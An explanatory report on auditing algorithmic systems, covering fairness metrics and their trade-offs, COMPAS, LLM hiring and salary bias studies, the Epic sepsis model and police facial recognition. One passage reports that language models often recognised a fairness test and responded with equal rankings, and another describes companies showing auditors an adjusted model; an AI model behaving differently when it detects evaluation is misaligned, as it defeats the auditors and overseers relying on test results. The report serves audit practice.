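Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works to a group's disadvantage. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is relevant to the job. The ratio does not reflect who applied. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders) gives the example of an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants, which produces an impact ratio of 1.

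The rule's official standing is now in doubt. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel noted in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that the Guidelines were still in effect but called them unconstitutional, partly because they pressure employers to consider race. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Liability for disparate impact would remain even without the Guidelines, as the law firm Constangy argues in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), so employers still have a reason to compute the ratio.

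### Why the metrics cannot all be equal

Suppose a model sorts job applicants from two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A would do the job well, but only a fifth of group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 500 | 200 |
| Selected | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
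| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Recall and precision are the same in both groups, so the model passes the same share of suitable applicants in each, and those who pass are equally likely to be suitable. Yet an unsuitable applicant in group A is four times as likely to pass as one in group B, and the impact ratio is 0.40, half the four-fifths threshold.

These gaps follow from the base rates. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, there are $pN \times TPR$ true positives. By the definition of precision, the number of false positives is the number of true positives times $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Dividing the false positives by the $(1-p)N$ people who lack the property gives:

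$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, for group B. When precision and recall are the same in both groups, only the factor $p/(1-p)$ can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. The result then differs too, except in the trivial cases where the model never selects the wrong person or never selects the right one.

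An engineer cannot close one gap without opening another. If group B's false positive rate rose to 20 per cent and its recall stayed the same, the model would select 160 unsuitable people along with the 160 suitable ones, and precision in that group would fall to 50 per cent. Equal selection rates would require selecting 500 people from group B, which has only 200 suitable people, so precision there could not exceed 40 per cent.

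Alexandra Chouldechova derived this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in 2016. If a score is calibrated in both groups, the groups must differ in their average score among people who have the property, among people who lack it, or both, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

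When base rates differ between groups, any realistic model fails some reasonable test and may pass another. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an opinion piece from ICLR Blogposts, warns that an audit firm paid by the organization it audits is under pressure to choose a metric that the model passes. Writing down the metric and its limit before the test begins leaves the firm less room to do so. The theorem doesn't excuse every gap, since a model can have a larger gap than the base rates alone would produce.

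### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's scores with defendants' later records in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending for both groups.

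Both sides were right about their own metric. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing program called AVOIR confirmed each side's claim when given that side's definition of fairness. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) explains how both claims can be true. If precision and recall are the same in two groups, each group's false positive rate is proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, which gives values of 1.04 and 0.64. Even with equal precision and recall, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because the tool also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants.

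ProPublica's metric measures how likely a defendant who will not reoffend is to be labelled high risk, which matters to that defendant. Northpointe's metric measures whether a score means the same thing for every group, which a judge who sees only the score needs to know. If the developer adjusted the scores to equalise false positive rates, a "high risk" label would mean a lower risk in one group than in the other. But Chouldechova also showed that a tool that is unbiased by Northpointe's metric can still have a disparate impact if people rated as high risk receive stricter penalties. The choice between the metrics is therefore partly a choice about how courts should use the score.

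Both sides could measure reoffending only through police records. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates of 51 and 39 per cent exaggerate the real difference, and this error affects both calculations.

### How much of a gap is chance

An audit with few cases can produce an alarming ratio by luck. Suppose the CV tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is exactly 0.80, on the line of the four-fifths rule. The usual 95 per cent interval for a difference between two selection rates $s_A$ and $s_B$, in samples of $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, is:

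$$(s_A - s_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_A(1-s_A)}{n_A} + \frac{s_B(1-s_B)}{n_B}}$$

The square root is 0.07, so the interval runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The data are compatible with a slight advantage for women and with a very large one for men. The interval for the impact ratio is roughly 0.59 to 1.09. With ten thousand people in each group, that interval would narrow to between 0.78 and 0.83. The auditor could then be sure that a gap exists, but still not whether the ratio is above or below the limit.

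Estimating error rates takes even more data, because each rate is calculated from only part of the group. If 100 applicants include 20 who would do the job well, recall is calculated from those 20 alone. If the measured recall is 80 per cent, the true recall could easily be anywhere from the low sixties to the high nineties.

Large samples bring a different problem, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant. Suppose the selection rates are 50 and 47 per cent. With tens of thousands of applicants, the difference is statistically significant, yet the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An auditor should report both the size of a gap and its confidence interval. Testing many groups at once also produces false alarms. Out of 36 comparisons with no real difference, nearly two will appear significant at the 5 per cent level on average, so careful auditors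 use a stricter significance threshold as they add comparisons.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known early audit of error rates is Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and were labelled by gender and skin type. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for women with darker skin but no more than 0.8 per cent for men with lighter skin, as Nandi (2025) recounts in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*. An audit that compared only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have found a smaller gap because it would have averaged over the other trait.

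Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, did much worse, with error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. Publicity seems to have prompted the named companies to improve, but not their competitors. The retest used the same photographs, so it did not directly measure how the new versions performed on other faces.

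### Language models that judge CVs

Auditors of language models have borrowed a method from economists, who sent employers matched fictitious applications under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black or distinctively White. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

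Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contribute to a gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference, 510 pairs out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

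Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence for the later models is strong, but the evidence for the earlier generation comes from only one product. The models also gave one-word answers, with reasoning switched off where possible, which may not match how an employer would use them.

The wording of an auditor's question can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. A model unaffected by gender would choose the woman half the time. Together the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and every model favoured women. When the models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the women's advantage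 was negligible. A slight preference can decide a forced choice between two similar CVs while barely changing an average score. Most of the models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested the effect of format directly. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. Unlike Rozado, they allowed ties. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups stayed significant after correction.

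A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a disparity, so the researchers planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, their method measured 0.48, but it was unreliable for disparities of 0.10 or less. For hiring, they collected enough extra data to rule out a penalty against Black names of more than about a twentieth of a place in the rankings. They could not set as tight a bound for lending or triage. Being first on the list improved a ranking by 0.11 of a place, which was about as large as any demographic effect they measured, or larger.

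Their work also shows how the choice of test cases can distort a measured disparity. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of applications, the contrast between groups seemed to shift by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under different names, the shift fell to 0.01.

Simplified test prompts may also understate the gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 per cent, and simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked without these details, failed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*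 (2026) similarly reports that five models assessing CVs in the standard Japanese format favoured women even when prompted to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

### Advice can lean the other way

A model that favours women when it picks candidates may still suggest lower pay for them. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for help with salary negotiations. In the main experiment, 80,000 queries described candidates with the same qualifications and varied only the first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at \$15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at \$1,594.

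The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate, and the rankings differed by gender in ways that an auditor who recorded only the salary figure would have missed. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, and company shares and relocation help ranked higher for men.

Gao and colleagues also audited three of these models. In interview decisions, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gender gap, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. Finding no disparity on one task is therefore poor evidence that the same model has none on another.

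*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller salary gap in the same direction. The study made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and had five mostly older models estimate a salary. The models estimated 0.98 to 2.82 per cent more for the male versions. But besides names, honorifics and pronouns, the versions also differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

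To separate the effect of gender from that of style, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and paired male names with female-coded wording, and female names with male-coded wording. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and other descriptions made up the rest. The overall figure from such an audit therefore combines a response to gender with a response to style. This may be realistic, since people do describe men and women differently, but an employer would need to know which part to fix.

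Audits of medical advice have found large differences too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on almost half of the medical questions it was asked. Auditors can measure these differences without knowing the correct answers, because nothing relevant to the advice changed.

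### One model, several tools, different verdicts

Software toolkits calculate disparity metrics automatically and attach a verdict, but their results differ. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared several approaches on the Adult Census data, a public dataset from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They trained decision trees to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year, then applied the demonstration settings of two open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, and the impact ratio that New York City's bias audit law requires.

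| Approach and metric | Women and men | Non-White and White people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360: difference in selection rates | −0.158, bias | −0.072, no bias |
| AI Fairness 360: ratio of selection rates | 2.85, bias | 1.56, bias |
| AI Fairness 360: difference in recall | −0.052, no bias | −0.012, no bias |
| Aequitas: ratio of selection rates | 0.35, failed | 0.64, failed |
| Aequitas: ratio of false positive rates | 0.33, failed | 0.70, failed |
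| Aequitas: ratio of false negative rates | 1.12, passed | 1.03, passed |
| New York: impact ratio on the deployment half of the data | 0.365, bias | 0.614, bias |

AI Fairness 360 gave opposite results for the same racial gap, depending on the metric. Its figures imply that about 20 per cent of White people and 13 per cent of non-White people received the favourable prediction. The difference of 7 percentage points looks small, but the ratio of 0.64 looks serious. (The toolkit reported the ratio as 1.56 because it divided the larger rate by the smaller.) When few people receive the favourable prediction, ratios tend to flag a disparity and differences tend not to, so an auditor who may choose the metric after seeing the results can often choose what the audit concludes.

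The disagreement over errors also comes from the original records, in which the share of men with high incomes was 19 points above the share of women. With base rates that far apart, a model that selected men and women at equal rates would have to make different kinds of mistakes about them, so it would fail on errors instead of selection rates. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that under such tools "every model will be deemed unfair".

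The gap was wider still when the attributes were combined. On the deployment half of the data, non-White women had an impact ratio of 0.258 against White men, lower than the ratio for women or for non-White people as a whole.

The comparison deserves some caution because two of the paper's three authors work for Eticas, and they present the company's broader method as the better one. They also judged how well the 1994 data represent the population partly by comparing them with the 2020 census. The paper lists a racial impact ratio of 0.369 for the training half, which looks like an error because both toolkits' outputs imply 0.64. None of this affects the main finding, which readers can check from those outputs.

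### Faults that disparity metrics miss

Every error rate is calculated as if the labels were correct, which is why the health tool looked fair when judged by the costs it predicted. In the Adult Census case, the labels were more unequal than the model's predictions, so a metric that gives a better score for matching the labels also gives a better score for copying any bias in them.

A comparison also requires a record of each person's group. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assume that organisations seldom collect such details once a system is in use, so they ran the two toolkits only on the training half. Records may become scarcer in the United States. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other bodies give the agency figures on race and sex. Auditors can guess a person's group from a name or address, but wrong guesses make the comparison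 less accurate.

The data also leave out people who never applied. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company keeps its acceptance rates for men and women equal. A model trained on its decisions learns to apply a higher standard to women, but the selection rates still show no disparity. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the applicants with the wider population or check how qualified the accepted men and women were.

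A result also holds only for the threshold the auditor tested. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and at a threshold of 70 the CV tool passes 300 men and 250 women. The impact ratio is 0.83. The employer then has too many candidates and raises the threshold to 80, which 150 men and 90 women reach. The ratio falls to 0.60, although the model is unchanged. To account for this, an auditor can compute the metric at every threshold the deployer might plausibly use.

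Finally, a company may show auditors a different model from the one it uses. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. A company could similarly give auditors a version adjusted for the audit, or replace the model the day after the test. Auditors can look for such differences by comparing their results with logs of live decisions, or by sending unannounced test cases through the same channel as real applications.

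A test may be recognisable to a language model even if nobody at the company intends to cheat. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one application under four names, the models' output described the request as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, and the models always ranked the candidates equally. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may simply reflect identical content. When the applications varied in quality, the output mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time. An auditor who wants to know how a model ranks real applicants has to hide the comparison in a batch of applications that looks like ordinary work.

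## How does an auditor judge a system in the setting where it is used?

An employer buys a CV-scoring tool to make better hires or reduce work, and whether it succeeds depends partly on how recruiters use the scores. Researchers call this combination of people and software "sociotechnical". *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) uses the term for the interactions between people and a technology. If recruiters in one office open every file and those in another open only files scoring 70 or above, the two offices run different systems on the same model, and an auditor could pass one and fail the other.

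### Where the system ends

Before testing anything, the auditor has to decide what counts as part of the system. One way is to start from a decision about a person, such as a rejection, trace everything that fed into it, and then follow what happens to the person afterwards. For the CV tool, the auditor would trace a rejection back through the threshold, the score and the text software to the uploaded PDF, and perhaps to the job advertisement that influenced who applied. They would then follow it forward to the rejection email and any complaint. Auditors have to stop somewhere, often where their access ends, and should report where they stopped. Davis and colleagues give the example of an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, in which the auditors examined a single product and thought it just as important to define what they had left out.

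The review by Davis and colleagues started from 4,259 documents and kept 58. From these, the researchers identify three sites of integration, or places where separate parts have to work together:

| Site | What has to fit together | What an auditor might check |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-component | Parts of one AI system | Whether sending health records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors |
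| System-environment | One AI system and the people and setting around it | How doctors work a diagnostic tool's advice into the way they prioritise patients |
| Multi-system | Two or more AI systems | How a language model's summaries of patient records affect a second model that predicts risk from them |

Aviation has had audits of this kind since the 1960s, and Davis and colleagues use two crashes to show why they matter. The crashes, both of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. According to analyses of the crashes, the control software had gone into service without adequate review of an update, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the lack of training.

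Multi-system sites are the hardest to audit because different companies often own the parts. In the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, auditors assessed the risks of the original model separately from those of the product built on it, and the companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. A company can also lose access to a supplier's model without warning, as happened to Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Its loss of access to Anthropic's Claude disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. An audit of Belo's software could have missed this risk unless its scope included the supplier.

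### What to ask, and where to look

An auditor should ask whether a task is worth automating before asking how well the tool does it. The evidence is in the documents behind the purchase, such as the business case and meeting minutes, and in interviews with the people who did the work before. For example, a recruiter who spends three minutes on each CV can read 1,000 in 50 hours. If an employer receives that many applications a year, a tool that sorts CVs saves little more than a week's work and introduces a new source of mistakes. The recruiters may also say that their real problem is too few good applicants, which a sorting tool won't fix.

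Even if the task is worth automating, the model has to predict what the decision depends on. The health tool failed here because it predicted costs, while the programme was meant to reach the sickest patients. A correct prediction is also of little use if it arrives after staff have acted. The auditor can check the logs to see whether scores appeared before people made their decisions.

To check whether the parts pass data correctly, the auditor sends test cases with known contents through the system and inspects what arrives at each stage. The auditor also checks the logs for sudden runs of blank fields or identical scores, which can mean that a software update has renamed a field or changed a date format. Few audits look for such faults. Davis and colleagues found that only 10.3 per cent of the documents they examined assessed compatibility (whether the connections between parts work) and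 8.6 per cent assessed completeness (whether each part has what it needs).

An auditor needs several kinds of evidence to learn what users see and do. In interviews, staff may describe the official procedure instead of their habits. Logs can record that a recruiter overruled a score, but they seldom record why. An auditor who sits beside the recruiters will notice workarounds, although people may work more carefully when someone is watching. To learn whether the tool improves the result, the auditor needs a field experiment. The employer turns the tool on for randomly chosen offices or weeks and compares the outcomes with those from the other offices or weeks.

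The people a system sorts also need a way to object, and an auditor can test the complaint procedure by using it. The auditor reads the rejection email to see whether it mentions the software, files a trial complaint, and counts how many past complaints led someone to change a decision. A lack of complaints proves little if applicants never learn that software scored them.

### When fewer cases are positive

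A model can pass a test in one place and disappoint in another even though nobody has changed it. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, which is another name for recall, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90 per cent of the cases without the property. Its developer tests it where 30 per cent of cases are positive, and a customer then uses it where 3 per cent are. In 1,000 cases at each site, the results are:

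| | Test site | Customer's site |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 300 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 240 | 24 |
| False alerts | 70 | 97 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 77% | 20% |

With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and base rate $p$, the share of alerts that are correct, or precision, is:

$$PPV = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

When positive cases become rarer, the model has fewer of them to find and more negative cases to flag by mistake. For 77 per cent of alerts to be correct again at the customer's site, the model could raise only 7 false alerts among 970 negative cases, which would take a specificity of 99.3 per cent. The customer's staff, who find nothing wrong in four out of five alerts, may reasonably start to ignore them. The auditor therefore needs the base rate at the place of use, which a developer's test report can't supply. That rate can also change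 over time, which is one form of drift.

Radiya-Dixit warns that police forces often judge facial recognition by its false positive rate, which can be low even when most matches are wrong. In an invented example, software scans a crowd of 10,000 people and reports 10 matches, of which 7 are wrong. The false matches make up only 0.07 per cent of the people scanned but 70 per cent of the matches.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one place to another. With real patients they often change as well.

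### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University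 of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the Michigan team, explained the discrepancy in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from IHPI, the university's health policy institute. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had counted its onset from when a clinician intervened. In effect, the model had learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients or hospitals, though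 he did not think its analysis was wrong. By the team's definition, 12 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. They would get fewer alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of cases and would miss at least as many at a higher threshold. Changing the threshold also wouldn't change the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

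Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of its late predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
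| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The last row is closest to what a doctor needs, and the model did slightly worse than chance on it. In 84.8 per cent of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up the clinicians' suspicions from the records. An earlier cut-off also leaves a model with less data, which may explain part of the drop. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. The objection is fair because an AUROC does not measure whether patients fare better.

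Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems that had each adjusted it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to recognise sepsis, so the second version had largely overcome the first one's worst fault.

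Most alerts were still wrong. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching 60 per cent of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alarms.

The base-rate formula is only a starting point, because a model's accuracy can also differ between sites. Among the patients tested, 4.1 per cent had sepsis at Michigan and 1.8 per cent at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Yet only 13 per cent of Michigan's alerts were correct, compared with 20 per cent of MetroHealth's, because the model's specificity was 83 per cent at Michigan and 96 per cent at MetroHealth. If the model had worked equally well at both, Michigan would have had the larger share of correct alerts. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's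 ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first version of the model also did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker people.

The study also found a fault in how data reach the model. During a patient's first hour in hospital, the second version is unreliable until the laboratory returns a complete blood count, and Epic recommends disregarding any scores before then. Wong and colleagues' published accuracy figures therefore exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8 per cent at Emory. To get reliable scores for them, a hospital would have to speed up its blood tests.

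How staff handle the alerts matters as much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area while the second version of the model ran without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when they represented each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score. It was 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether high scores preceded sepsis within the next eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

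The researchers then simulated the common practice of muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after an alarm, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alarm early in the day can mute alerts during the hours when sepsis develops. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to spare staff from too many alerts, but it may also cause staff to miss the ones that matter. However, the Boston hospitals were testing the unadjusted version, and the adjusted versions in the four-system study scored 0.75 to 0.85 on a similar test with a 12-hour window.

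### Whether an alert changes care

These accuracy figures do not show that patients benefit, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. Hospitals can test it by introducing an alert at different sites in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes one such trial of an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. On the trial's main measure of early treatment, the rate was 39.0 per cent in one group and 38.9 per cent in the other. The alert did not noticeably affect the time to antibiotics or the frequency of shock.

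Other alerts have worked. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis warning also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. This trial may have had a better result than the first because it gave a particular person a reason to act, though the two also differed in their patients and models.

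When random assignment is impossible, an auditor can sometimes compare patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, except that only patients above the threshold trigger an alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* summarises a hospital study that made this comparison for an alert that brought a nurse and a doctor together to discuss the patient. Near the threshold, the alert and discussion reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. The method requires only good logs, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

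### Facial recognition in British policing

The sepsis studies focus on accuracy, workload and treatment. Radiya-Dixit's audit of police facial recognition in England and Wales also covers law, oversight and redress. In the systems it examines, software compares a person's face with a watchlist, and an officer reviews any match before deciding whether to stop the person.

Radiya-Dixit's audit is a list of yes-or-no questions, each worth one point and with an explanation. The questions cover legal standards, technical reliability, human decision-making, and expertise and oversight. Radiya-Dixit drew them from government guidance and earlier research, then revised them after talking to 35 people from police organisations, government, universities and civil society.

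In the summer of 2022, Radiya-Dixit applied the questions to live facial recognition trials by South Wales Police (2017 to 2019) and London's Metropolitan Police (2016 to 2019), and to a South Wales trial of a phone app (2021 to 2022). All three failed to meet minimum legal and ethical standards. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, and the ethics body that oversaw its trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection, judging by the available notes of its meetings. The Metropolitan Police published neither an evaluation of racial or gender bias before its trials nor demographic data on the arrests that followed. None of the deployments ensured a reliable human check on matches or offered clear redress to people harmed by a mistake.

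A test of the software's error rates would not reveal most of these findings. Even a perfectly accurate system could scan people at a protest without a proper legal basis. The Court of Appeal had already ruled in August 2020 that the live trials in South Wales were unlawful, which supports the audit's conclusion about that case.

The audit relies on public information, so outsiders can repeat it without the police's cooperation. But a "no" can mean either that a force skipped a safeguard or that it never published the evidence. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), in a later paper on the same audit, think it is useful for audits to reveal what is not transparent. That is reasonable for judging openness, but less so for judging whether the police tested for bias. Radiya-Dixit also chose the three cases partly because they were well known, and refined the questions after trying them on these cases.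 The failure of all three is therefore only weak evidence about police forces in general, though it is strong evidence about these deployments.

### Swapping people's advertisements

Documents and logs don't show how users would respond if the system behaved differently. Auditors of online platforms often avoid this question by replacing users with automated accounts, whose identical behavior makes differences in the platform's output easier to detect. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) studied real people instead. They built Intervenr, a browser tool that records the content participants receive and can alter it before they see it, and used it to test the claim that targeted advertisements work better than untargeted ones.

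The two-week study had 244 paid participants and collected over 500,000 advertisements. In the first week, Intervenr only recorded the advertisements that reached each person. The researchers had paired participants at random, and in the second week Intervenr replaced each person's advertisements with their partner's. The replacements were realistic, since advertisers had sent them to a real person, but they were not targeted at the viewer.

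On a seven-point scale, participants rated their interest in their own advertisements at 3.89 and in their partner's at 2.74. Their ratings for how well the advertisements represented them were 4.10 and 2.77. Targeting therefore made a clear difference, although even people's own advertisements left them roughly neutral. But after a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, participants rated them more highly than they had before the swap. The researchers suspect that targeting works partly through repetition rather than a good match between the person and the product.

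Every participant went through the swap, so no comparison group kept its own advertisements. A general change in mood probably doesn't explain the result, because interest in people's own advertisements fell slightly while interest in their partner's rose. One week is too short to show how far people would have adapted. Of the 402 people who completed the set-up, only 244 reached the end.

An audit with automated accounts could not have detected this adjustment. The method also transfers reasonably well to other systems. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used it to switch participants on Twitter/X between the platform's algorithmic timeline and a chronological one. But it suits only systems where experiments are acceptable. Lam and colleagues point out that auditors could not ethically have judges use a series of different algorithms to sentence real defendants.

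### Should an audit question a system's purpose?

Some researchers want auditors to go further and ask whether a system should exist and who has power over it. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) make this case by asking auditors to learn from the history of their field. Algorithm audits descend from social science experiments that measured discrimination in housing and employment. Those experiments grew out of a tradition of social justice, in which researchers often worked with the affected communities, but scholars have argued that the field later drifted from that tradition's aims.

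If auditors of facial recognition check only whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others, the natural remedy is to make it more accurate for everyone. Radiya-Dixit argues that greater accuracy could perfect the software as a tool of mass surveillance, and that a good audit result should not count as permission to deploy it. An auditor who measures only accuracy takes the software's purpose as given, which favours whoever chose that purpose.

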